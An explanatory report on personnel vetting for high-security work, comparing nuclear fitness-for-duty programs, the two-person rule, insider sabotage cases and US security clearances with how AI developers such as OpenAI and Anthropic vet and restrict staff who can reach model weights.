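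Nuclear plants bring in large numbers of temporary workers when they shut down to refuel, and many of these workers travel from plant to plant. Operators therefore share a database that records who has access and whose access a company has denied or ended. A new plant can rely on recent checks instead of repeating them, and a person whom one plant removed for cause can't hide this when applying to another. However, a mistaken entry follows the worker across the whole industry, so the right to correct it is very important. AI developers constantly hire from one another and could benefit from a similar register, but it would carry the same risk.

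The attacks of September 11, 2001 strongly shaped the present rules. Within days, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned plants to be more alert about access, and it then reviewed its whole security program, according to its *Access Authorization*. The agency's later orders made background investigations more thorough, according to the preamble to a security rule in the Federal Register (2009), though the details remain protected.

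### Fitness for duty and what the tests find

Power plants must also run a fitness-for-duty program covering drugs, alcohol and fatigue under a separate regulation, 10 CFR Part 26. Staff in the most safety-critical jobs may not normally work more than 16 hours in any 24-hour period. Many AI engineers would not be used to such a limit in the final days of a large training run.

Plants test people before granting access, at random afterwards, and whenever there is reason for suspicion. In 2000, 1.41 percent of 68,333 tests before access were positive, compared with 0.39 percent of 51,955 random tests and nearly 16 percent of 883 tests prompted by suspicion (138 positives), according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000*.

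A test prompted by a supervisor's or colleague's suspicion was therefore about 40 times as likely to be positive as a random one. Random tests still found more users in total because plants conducted so many of them. Random testing presumably also deters some drug use, an effect that test results don't show.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023) gives more recent figures on attempts to cheat, which include refusing to give a sample, adding a chemical to it or handing in someone else's urine. The penalty is permanent loss of unescorted access.

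| Year | Known attempts to cheat | Share of all drug-testing violations | Share by contractors and vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 305 | 31.9% | 97.7% |
| 2018 | 298 | 31.0% | 95.6% |
| 2019 | 307 | 34.5% | 97.4% |
| 2020 | 288 | 34.4% | 96.2% |
| 2021 | 274 | 29.2% | 94.5% |
| 2022 (draft) | 264 | 29.6% | 93.6% |

Nearly a third of the violations were attempts to cheat, counting only those that were caught. Plants identified between 67 and 78 percent of these attempts in tests before access, which applicants expect and can prepare for. Contractors and vendors made almost all of the attempts, which may partly reflect how often they apply for access as they move between sites. The NRC's figures don't include the number of tests, so the decline since 2019 may not mean that cheating has become rarer. The pattern is a warning for any vetting scheme that concentrates on permanent employees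 while giving outside workers similar access.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed to relax parts of the program. The number of random tests that plants conduct each year currently equals 50 percent of the number of people covered. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the proposal would keep that rate for contractors, vendors and employees in critical jobs, but reduce it to 25 percent for other employees, because those employees have tested positive and cheated on tests less often. If every draw is independent, a person has about a 39 percent chance of being randomly tested at least once in a year at the higher rate and about 22 percent at the lower. DOE's weapons program tests everyone at least once a year.

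The proposal would also allow saliva tests in all circumstances. Staff can directly watch saliva being collected, which makes cheating harder. Refresher training would take place every two years instead of every year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimated that the whole package, which covers much more than drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The comment period ended on July 27. AI developers would have to begin without the decades of test results that a nuclear regulator can use to argue about where to relax the rules.

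### Radioactive sources in hospitals and small companies

Employers make similar decisions about people who work with strong radioactive sources, such as those hospitals use to irradiate blood and contractors use to inspect welds. Terrorists could use the material in a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactivity with ordinary explosives. Under 10 CFR Part 37, the employer must find each person "trustworthy and reliable" before allowing unescorted access. A reviewing official at the company or hospital checks the person's identity, education, character, reputation and last seven years of employment, along with a fingerprint-based FBI criminal record. The employer repeats the criminal record check every ten years. Part 37 does not require a psychological assessment or drug test, so a small business can run the scheme without employing a doctor.

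In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, described a case that shows how much discretion an employer can have. A company had given unescorted access to someone with two convictions for making terroristic threats. The decision may have been defensible, because the threats were of violence against individuals and were unrelated to an attack on the country. But the government had only supplied the relevant record, and a private company that needed a worker had decided what it meant.

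The NRC itself decides whom to clear when the material could be used to make a bomb. Under rules for certain fuel facilities, which FindLaw reprints in part, people need NRC authorization for any job in which they could steal nuclear material alone or with someone who lacks the same authorization. The two-person rule is also meant to prevent a person from doing harm without another vetted person's help.

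### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out certain tasks on it alone. At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to see what is happening and know the task well enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step by the other. A guard who doesn't understand the work does not count, and neither does a colleague at the other end of the workshop.

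The two-person rule makes vetting more effective. Suppose 2 percent of authorized people would misuse their access. If pairs are random, both members would misuse it in one pair out of 2,500. Better vetting that halves the share to 1 percent cuts this to a quarter, or one pair in 10,000. The benefit is smaller if disloyal people can choose their partners, or if one recruiter has approached both members of a pair. Managers can reduce these risks by changing the pairs often and keeping employees from arranging their own shifts.

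In practice, the second person gets bored. People who have worked together for years trust each other, so they look at their phones or sign a form without checking, and a junior technician may not dare to question a senior one. A second approval for copying model weights therefore protects the weights only if the approver understands the request and feels free to refuse it. The two-person rule also takes a lot of labour, so nuclear sites apply it only to particular rooms and tasks.

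### Doel-4 and the worst practices

On August 5, 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel-4 nuclear reactor in Belgium and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its turbine. The turbine overheated and was badly damaged. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed out of service until December. Outsiders estimated the cost at more than $100 million. No radiation escaped, because the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The authorities treated it as sabotage by an insider but have not publicly identified a culprit.

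The saboteur at Doel almost certainly had authorized access and needed no partner, special tool or advanced knowledge of reactors. The operator afterwards installed more cameras and restricted unaccompanied access to sensitive areas. The investigation also drew attention to Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who had passed a security check and inspected welds at Doel before leaving in 2012 to fight with jihadists in Syria. He had no known connection with the sabotage, but he is a clear example of someone who passed vetting and then changed, or whose intentions the vetters missed.

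Four months before the sabotage, Matthew Bunn of Harvard and Scott Sagan of Stanford had published *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which draws ten lessons from failures at nuclear sites and elsewhere. They warn managers against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organizations, or that background checks will solve them. One of their examples is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, which no check on employees' honesty could have prevented. Criminals took the families of two honest employees hostage and forced the men to help empty the vault of more than £26 million.

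Bunn and Sagan also doubt that organizations will act on warning signs. Before Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, colleagues and superiors had heard him express extreme views, yet his evaluations stayed favourable. A bad evaluation takes work to justify and may lead to a complaint, and a good one helps move a difficult colleague to another post. This is a serious problem for every scheme that depends on supervisors and peers, including the suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents.

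The guide is a collection of cases where security failed, so it can't show how often the same practices cause no trouble, or how many attacks good vetting has prevented. It is more useful as a list of things to test. A company could check, for instance, whether staff follow its security rules when they are busy, and whether two insiders working together could defeat a control that would stop one acting alone.

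Another of its cases concerns Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear facility in Podolsk, who stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months in 1992. He knew how much material the plant expected to lose in processing and kept each theft within that allowance. The accounting system raised no alarm, and the police found the uranium only by chance, when they arrested him with acquaintances who had stolen batteries. An AI company employee who knows the limits on outgoing data could take the same approach, which is a reason to add up each person's transfers over months and to keep the exact alarm thresholds from the people they apply to.

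## Security clearances: investigating a life and weighing it

A security clearance is a government's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. The three main levels of American clearance are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. The nuclear weapons program and the smallpox rules both require a clearance in addition to their own checks. For most people, an official reads the whole investigation file and decides whether to trust them, rather than letting a score or fixed list settle the outcome.

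To see a particular classified document, a person needs both a clearance and a "need to know", which means that their job requires the information. An AI developer could similarly limit weights access to staff who have passed a check and whose jobs require it.

### From sponsor to decision

Laura is an invented applicant, a 34-year-old American engineer whom a defence contractor has hired for a Top Secret project. She cannot apply for a clearance on her own, so her employer has to put her forward and show that the work requires access.

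The applicant begins with Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It asks for ten years of addresses and jobs, the names of people who can confirm them, and details of foreign contacts, arrests, drug use and debts. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime. The government has started to replace the form with a simpler one, but collected only a few hundred of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that runs vetting reform. The council also reported that investigators sent back 2.9 percent of submissions in that quarter. Incomplete forms and missing fingerprints are common reasons, and each rejected case takes 12.5 days on average to resolve.

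The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of the federal government's background investigations, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). DCSA is part of the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War. DCSA investigators compare Laura's fingerprints with FBI files, obtain her credit report, confirm her degrees and past jobs, and interview her at length.

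Investigators may then talk to her employers, neighbours, friends and family. A former CIA official describes these steps in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The CIA also gives applicants a polygraph test, and the official's own clearance took about six months.

Laura may be able to start work before the full investigation ends, because officials can make a preliminary determination from the form, the fingerprints and a few of the most informative checks. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates from incomplete data that about 80 percent of federal workers undergoing vetting do not have to wait for the final decision. Preliminary determinations for high-risk jobs took about 24 days in the latest quarter.

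Early access is risky if nobody makes sure the investigation follows. The former CIA official cites a press report that an aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, and repeatedly declined to begin it. The aide has since received a clearance. A developer that lets new engineers start before their checks are complete could have their provisional access end automatically on a set date.

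After the investigation, the file goes to an adjudicator, who usually decides without meeting the applicant. DCSA makes 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Intelligence agencies and some others decide for their own staff.

### The thirteen guidelines

Adjudicators across the government use the same criteria, set out in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*. The Director of National Intelligence sets clearance policy under the title of Security Executive Agent, and these guidelines, known as SEAD 4, took effect in June 2017. There are thirteen:

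| Guideline | Example of a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Support for espionage or sabotage against the country |
| B. Foreign influence | A relative abroad through whom a foreign state could apply pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Failure to report a foreign passport |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | A lie on the questionnaire |
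| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts, or wealth with no known legal source |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunkenness at work |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | A positive drug test |
| I. Psychological conditions | Failure to follow treatment for a condition that may impair judgement |
| J. Criminal conduct | Credible evidence of a crime, even without a charge |
| K. Handling protected information | Storage of secret files on a personal device |
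| L. Outside activities | Work for a foreign organization |
| M. Use of information technology | Unauthorized entry into a computer system |

Each guideline lists facts that may count against a person and facts that may reduce the concern. Adjudicators also consider how serious the conduct was, how recently and how often it happened, how old the person was, why they did it, and whether they are likely to do it again. SEAD 4 calls this the whole-person concept. Adjudicators may approve someone only if access is clearly consistent with the national interest, and they must resolve any doubt against the applicant.

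The approach can be stricter or more lenient than the fixed list of disqualifications for select agents. A person can lose a clearance because a credible witness accuses them of theft, even if they are never charged. But someone with an old felony conviction and a clean record for the fifteen years since may receive a clearance, although the FBI would have to report the same person as barred from handling anthrax.

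Congress has nevertheless imposed a few fixed bars, through a 2008 law called the Bond Amendment. No agency may clear a current unlawful drug user or an addict, and no official can waive this rule. For the most closely restricted material, including intelligence sources and nuclear weapons data, the law also bars people who have served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, people with a dishonourable discharge, and people whom a court or agency has found mentally incompetent. Officials can waive these three bars in deserving cases.

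SEAD 4 also forbids adjudicators from drawing a negative conclusion from mental health counselling alone. That should reassure people who fear, like the missile officers, that seeing a counsellor will end their careers, but it may not reassure them completely, because an adjudicator can still consider a professional opinion that a condition impairs someone's judgement.

### Weighing Laura's case

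Laura's file contains a debt, a foreign parent and past drug use. She disclosed all three on her form.

She lost her job in 2023 and divorced the same year. She stopped paying her credit cards, and by the end of 2024 she owed $31,000. In early 2025 she agreed a repayment plan through a non-profit credit counsellor, and she has made every payment since. Her father, a retired schoolteacher, is a Brazilian citizen who lives in Recife. She calls him every week and sends him $200 a month. She also smoked cannabis on most weekends until 14 months before she applied, which was legal under state law but illegal under federal law.

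| Issue | Facts against her | Facts in her favour |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | She left bills unpaid for more than a year and took a $4,000 holiday during that time | Job loss and divorce caused the problem, and she is keeping to a repayment plan |
| Father in Brazil | They are close, and he partly depends on her money | He has no connection to the government or military, and her home and career are in the United States |
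| Cannabis | Her use was regular, fairly recent and illegal under federal law | She stopped before applying, disclosed it and has promised in writing not to resume |

SEAD 4 accepts job loss and divorce as causes of debt that are largely beyond a person's control, but she must also have responded responsibly. The holiday suggests that for a while she did not. Her best evidence is her record of payments, so a single missed instalment last month would probably worry the adjudicator more than the $31,000.

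SEAD 4 excuses foreign contact so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk. Laura's weekly calls to her father are neither, so her case for a clearance depends on who he is and where he lives. If he were a retired colonel in a country whose intelligence services often target Americans, the same calls and payments would be much more serious.

SEAD 4 doesn't set a number of months after which past drug use stops mattering. The adjudicator would ask whether Laura has established a pattern of abstinence and whether she still spends her weekends with the friends she smoked with. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reviewed denials from 2025 and found that drug cases usually involved people who hadn't disclosed their use or who said they intended to continue because their state allowed it.

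Her debt also makes the payments to her father more worrying, since she is sending money abroad while she owes it at home. Because she disclosed the cannabis, nobody can threaten to reveal it to her employer. The system considers individual circumstances, so adjudicators can reach different decisions on the same case. One could reasonably approve her, perhaps on condition that she submits regular financial statements, while a more cautious one could decide that she has not been reliable for long enough and refuse.

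Suppose instead that Laura had left the cannabis off her form and a former neighbour had mentioned it. Applicants who refuse to answer investigators truthfully are normally refused clearance, so she would probably fail for lying rather than for using cannabis. A deliberate lie also matters more to an AI developer than weekend cannabis use, because the developer depends on staff to report their own mistakes.

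Clearance investigators learn much more about Laura than the FBI check for select agents would reveal, but they also compile a detailed file on her private life, and she could not have predicted the decision.

### Refusal, appeal and the courts

If the adjudicator intends to refuse, Laura can contest the decision under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which covers contractor employees. She receives a written statement of reasons and has 20 days to answer each allegation under oath. She can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, bring a lawyer and question witnesses. The government must prove any facts she disputes, but she has to persuade the judge that she is nevertheless a safe choice. Either side can appeal the result to a board. If she loses, she must generally wait a year before applying again.

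An ordinary court is unlikely to help someone who is refused a clearance. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, who lost his job at a submarine refit base in Washington State after the Navy refused him a clearance. The Navy cited his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them and his past drinking. The Supreme Court ruled five to three that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the Navy was right to refuse him. The board could check only matters such as whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

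In *Egan*, the Supreme Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that officials experienced in protecting secrets are better placed to make it than outsiders. It added that nobody has a right to a clearance. Lower courts have since relied on *Egan* to reject many lawsuits, including discrimination claims that would require a judge to second-guess an adjudicator. *Webster v. Doe*, which the Supreme Court decided the same year, still allows some constitutional claims.

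The judges have a practical reason for restraint, since a court that wrongly restores access could cause serious harm. But their restraint can also leave an adjudicator's prejudice uncorrected. *Egan* does not protect a private AI developer that refuses an employee access to weights under its own rules, and the developer may have to justify the decision in court like any other employer.

### Continuous vetting

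Until recently, the government usually reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances about every five years. If someone ran into debt a month after a review, the problem might go unnoticed until the next one. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, replaces these reviews with continuous vetting. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

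Under continuous vetting, computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for the names of cleared people. A new arrest or unpaid loan produces an alert, and staff check whether it refers to the right person and whether it matters. Some alerts lead to a fresh investigation. Cleared people must also report many events themselves, such as foreign travel, and update their questionnaires every five years.

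If Laura stopped paying her creditors after receiving her clearance, an alert would probably reveal it within months. But alerts would not show that she had come to despise her employer, or that a new friend worked for a foreign intelligence service. Colleagues remain the best source for changes like these, as they are in nuclear work.

According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA's system covers about 984,000 employees of private companies, roughly a quarter of the people enrolled at its current level of checks. Alissa Czyz, who directs the Government Accountability Office's work on the subject, told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* (2026) that the number of alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the third quarter of 2025.

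More alerts are useful only if somebody resolves them. The number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's supplementary figures. Company representatives complained to DCSA that they could not find out how long a case would take, ClearanceJobs reported. Some people with open cases continue in trusted jobs, then find that they cannot move to a new project. An AI developer that bought a similar monitoring service would need enough staff to examine the alerts and a deadline for doing so.

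### The stolen files and their replacement system

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. The intrusions exposed vetting files on more than 22 million people, according to Czyz. The hackers also took about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed hackers linked to China, whose government denied responsibility.

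A completed questionnaire lists a person's debts, relatives and past mistakes, all information a foreign recruiter would want. If the files are stolen, they remain useful for decades because people can't change their fingerprints or family history. An AI developer with files on everyone who can copy its weights would hold a smaller collection than a government does, but still a very attractive one. The developer could reduce the danger by recording only the outcome of most checks and deleting the evidence once the time for an appeal has passed.

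The government responded to the theft by making the Department of Defense responsible for the computer systems. In 2016 the department began developing a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services. It expected to finish in 2019 but missed that date and several later ones, and it paused development in 2024. It now plans to modernize the old systems instead of building an entirely new one, and to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027.

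By the end of fiscal year 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion developing the new system and maintaining the old ones. It expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. Czyz judged this cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, because managers had not worked out which delays would hold up the whole project or analysed the risk of delay. The date for completing Trusted Workforce 2.0 has slipped from 2026 to 2028. The old systems that DCSA took over in 2020 still run on the Office of Personnel Management's network.

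### How long a clearance takes, and how many people fail

The latest averages for company employees, which ClearanceJobs reported from a DCSA presentation in 2026, show that a contractor should expect to wait about eight months for a Top Secret clearance:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
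| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

At both clearance levels, deciding a case takes longer than gathering the facts, so adding investigators would not by itself fix the delays. Reading a complicated life history and writing a defensible judgement takes time that a fixed list of disqualifying facts would save.

In 2026, DCSA began counting every case when reporting clearance times; it had previously counted only the fastest 90 percent. On the old measure, a Top Secret clearance for a company employee took 227 days in the last three months of 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Comparing figures from before and after the change does not show whether the process has become slower.

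The government-wide trend looks better. The fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days in early 2026, down from 206 a year earlier, against a target of 75. Pending DCSA investigations fell from 259,000 in the summer of 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by June. The Performance Accountability Council's supplementary report gives a total of more than 152,000 for the same quarter, perhaps because it includes more kinds of case.

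Older timing figures also warrant caution. GAO checked selected agencies' timing statistics for one quarter of 2024 against their case records and found that 86 percent were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20 percent. Most errors came from a calculation method that made the process look faster than it was. Agencies have since corrected the method, but some of the apparent slowdown before 2025 may be hard to interpret.

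No official refusal rate exists for the whole government, and none appears to be available for 2025 or 2026. The best recent figure is from the Department of Defense, whose adjudicators closed 836,461 cases in fiscal year 2021 and recorded 1,810 of them, or about 0.22 percent, as denied or revoked, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*. That total also includes simpler decisions about building passes and fitness for employment, so the rate for clearances alone may be higher. Six years earlier, the CIA refused 8.5 percent and the Defense Intelligence Agency 0.0 percent.

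Agencies probably differ so much because they recruit different people and count different things. A CIA applicant who gives up after a difficult polygraph might count as a refusal in one system and a withdrawal in another. At the Department of Defense, roughly one case in 460 went against the person, compared with one in 235 for select agents, and this low rate is just as hard to interpret.

### Why an AI company cannot order clearances

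An AI developer might reasonably want the government to investigate its staff this way, but it can't simply pay for the service. The company normally needs a facility clearance before its employees can hold clearances for work on a classified contract. A facility clearance is the government's finding that the company itself is eligible for access to classified information.

A company cannot nominate itself for a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the company needs classified information for a specific contract, according to the National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101*. The company then has 20 days to submit a package that includes its ownership structure, a security agreement and a list of its key managers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines every parent company and private equity investor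 for foreign ownership or influence. Large developers with overseas investors could find this review difficult.

DCSA aims to complete these company checks within 14 days in 90 percent of cases. A facility clearance brings continuing government inspection of the workplace as well as investigation of the staff. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA conducted more than 4,600 security reviews of cleared contractors and recorded more than 800 violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

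The main obstacle for an AI developer is that model weights are not normally classified. The government generally classifies only information that it owns, produces or controls, which excludes a private company's model unless the government has some special role in it. An engineer who works only on such a model does not need access to classified information, and so has no basis for a clearance. A developer with a defence contract can obtain clearances for the employees who work on it, but not for everyone else who can copy the weights.

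SEAD 4 also covers "sensitive positions", whose holders could seriously damage national security even without access to classified information. That description could easily fit someone who controls the weights of a very capable model. But the position must be in a federal agency or support one, so a purely commercial job does not qualify. The government would need a new policy to extend clearances to these staff, and developers cannot do so themselves under the present rules.

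### Citizenship and the narrow exception

Only US citizens are eligible for an American security clearance, so permanent residents do not qualify, regardless of their record or how long they have lived in the country. Naturalized citizens are eligible, and a second nationality does not by itself disqualify an applicant.

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, allows a narrow exception called a Limited Access Authorization. An agency can grant one to a non-citizen if the person has special expertise and the agency has a compelling reason to involve them in a particular project. Investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of the person's life, and the person may see only information that the United States could release to their country of citizenship. Company employees can see material classified no higher than Secret, and they cannot see several kinds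 of material at any level, including most intelligence.

A Limited Access Authorization permits a person to work on one project and, unlike a clearance, can't be taken to another job. It could help a developer that needed one foreign specialist for a classified contract, but it would not work for a research group with many foreign members, because each would need a separate justification and might be allowed to see different material.

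### The British levels

Google DeepMind is based in London, where the rules differ. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a pre-employment check rather than a clearance, covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check looks for links to terrorism. A Security Check adds a credit check and allows regular access to Secret material. Developed Vetting adds a long interview, a closer look at finances and enquiries with people who know the applicant, and allows regular unsupervised access to Top Secret material. The government usually expects five years' residence in the United Kingdom for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, but many jobs at the Security Check level are open to foreign nationals. DeepMind could carry out most of the baseline checks as an ordinary employer, but it would need a government sponsor for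 the higher levels, as in the United States.

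## What AI developers check today

AI developers cannot order clearances for their commercial staff, so they have to decide for themselves whom to trust with model weights. Some start-ups may hardly check at all. John Carlin, a lawyer and former Justice Department official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". Some of these start-ups were under pressure from investors to launch products quickly. Google and Microsoft, according to the same article, had invested in counter-espionage for years.

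As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed a European code of practice that provides for background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights. OpenAI has specialists in insider risk, and Anthropic uses controls that require two people to authorize an action. It is much harder to tell how thorough the background checks are or whether anyone fails them. Developers may do more than they disclose, because describing the checks would help a spy prepare for them. Anthropic has removed parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its safety goals, from the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections.

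### OpenAI

OpenAI says in its notices for US jobs that it conducts background checks within the limits of local laws on the use of criminal records. A spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that the company has a security team with experience in insider risk, according to a report republished by Mint. These statements don't show whether OpenAI investigates an engineer who can copy the weights more thoroughly than someone in sales.

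In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had recently increased its vetting of staff and tightened its control of sensitive information. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which relays the report, gives no details of the vetting but describes the new limits on access. Under a system called "tenting", employees could see a project's code and data, or discuss the project, only if the company had admitted them to it. One person complained that at first "you either had everything or nothing". Some rooms required a fingerprint scan, and OpenAI disconnected part of its infrastructure from outside networks.

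These changes reportedly accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, which staff vetting would not have prevented. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

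OpenAI also trains employees to recognize attempts to recruit them, people familiar with the sessions told the Wall Street Journal. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Trainers warn about offers of money and romance, and tell staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office. They advise wiping whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

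The training works only if employees report such approaches, and someone who has already accepted a favour or started an affair may be too frightened to do so.

In November 2026, a Reuters story carried by NDTV cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Some staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

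OpenAI replied that the shared repository does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

The two accounts are compatible, because the employees were mainly describing code and research notes while OpenAI was defending its protection of the weights. But code can be worth stealing too. The speaker in *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out that an important research secret may be only a few lines long, which makes it harder to guard than a huge file of weights. If OpenAI gave deeper checks only to people with access to the weights, it would miss many who can read such secrets. If it investigated everyone who can read the code, it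 might have to investigate most of its technical staff. Dividing the code between projects first would leave fewer people to investigate for each secret.

Outsiders can also get in through honest employees' accounts. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

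Reliability programs depend on managers who act when staff report a concern. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives because they thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said executives told them the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could be released on time. An employee who has seen such a warning about AI models fail may be less willing to report a colleague who is behaving strangely.

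In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to improving security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. OpenAI said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three sources said it had not done before.

### Hiring former intelligence officers

AI companies have also begun to recruit people who used to catch spies. In *Help wanted*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times from November 2026, Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, called counter-intelligence recruitment at the leading AI companies a new phenomenon. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and about $500,000 a year, well above public-sector salaries.

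The best-known appointments are advisers and directors. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, sit on a national security advisory council that Anthropic launched in August 2025. They can tell executives what a foreign intelligence service is likely to try, but they do not interview applicants or read references.

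The job notices are better evidence of daily work. OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator with counter-intelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated attackers. An investigator can follow up a suspicious contact or an odd pattern of downloads, which is part of continuous vetting. Anthropic's engineer would mostly study adversaries outside the company. Both developers were apparently still adding to these teams in late 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty.

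Security teams may have little power over the most senior people. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over how executives behave. A chief executive who ignores the rules can be at least as dangerous as an engineer who does, and could also dismiss the investigator. In government nuclear work, an outside authority resolves this problem, but a private developer would need its board to protect the head of security.

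### Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about limiting access than about investigating people. *Frontier Model Security*, an early Anthropic paper, recommended that no one have permanent access to critical systems. An employee would give a business reason and ask a colleague to approve temporary access.

In October 2024 Anthropic listed the security measures it planned for more capable models, and noted that many were already in place. They included:

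- several internal clearance levels, with permissions that depend on a person's job;
- temporary access to weights, which an employee obtains by giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting another employee's approval;
- research tools that do not give users direct access to the weights;
- an insider threat program that encourages staff to report risks;
- monitoring of who uses the weights, and fake weights as bait for intruders;
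- tests in which outside specialists act as disloyal insiders.

The internal clearance levels are the company's own and are unrelated to government clearances. The list was not binding and does not mention background checks, although a company could conduct them without listing them in a security plan. The list's technical measures are quite close to RAND's recommendations, and the decoy weights could catch someone who had passed every background check.

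Anthropic put its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the security measures are meant to protect the weights from non-state attackers. They included two-person authorization systems and limits on how much data can leave the network.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders this standard covers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from those the ASL-3 security standard must protect against. Version 2.2, effective May 14, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor. The company still counted internal employees among the attackers it aimed to stop, and promised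 strong controls against "basic insider risk", according to the policy text quoted in a critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

The footnote defined basic and sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A basic insider had no permanent or temporary access to systems that process the weights, while a sophisticated insider had such access or could request it. So when Anthropic activated ASL-3, it did not claim that the standard would stop an employee who worked with the weights from stealing them. Two-person approval and data limits would still hinder that employee, but vetting matters most for sophisticated insiders.

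The same post argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams must cover the teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Cloud companies employ the people who maintain the machines in their data centres, and an AI developer renting those machines has to rely largely on the cloud company to vet them. Contractors create a similar gap. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, reports that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. Using a model is different from obtaining its weights, but the incident shows how unvetted people can end up with an outside worker's permissions.

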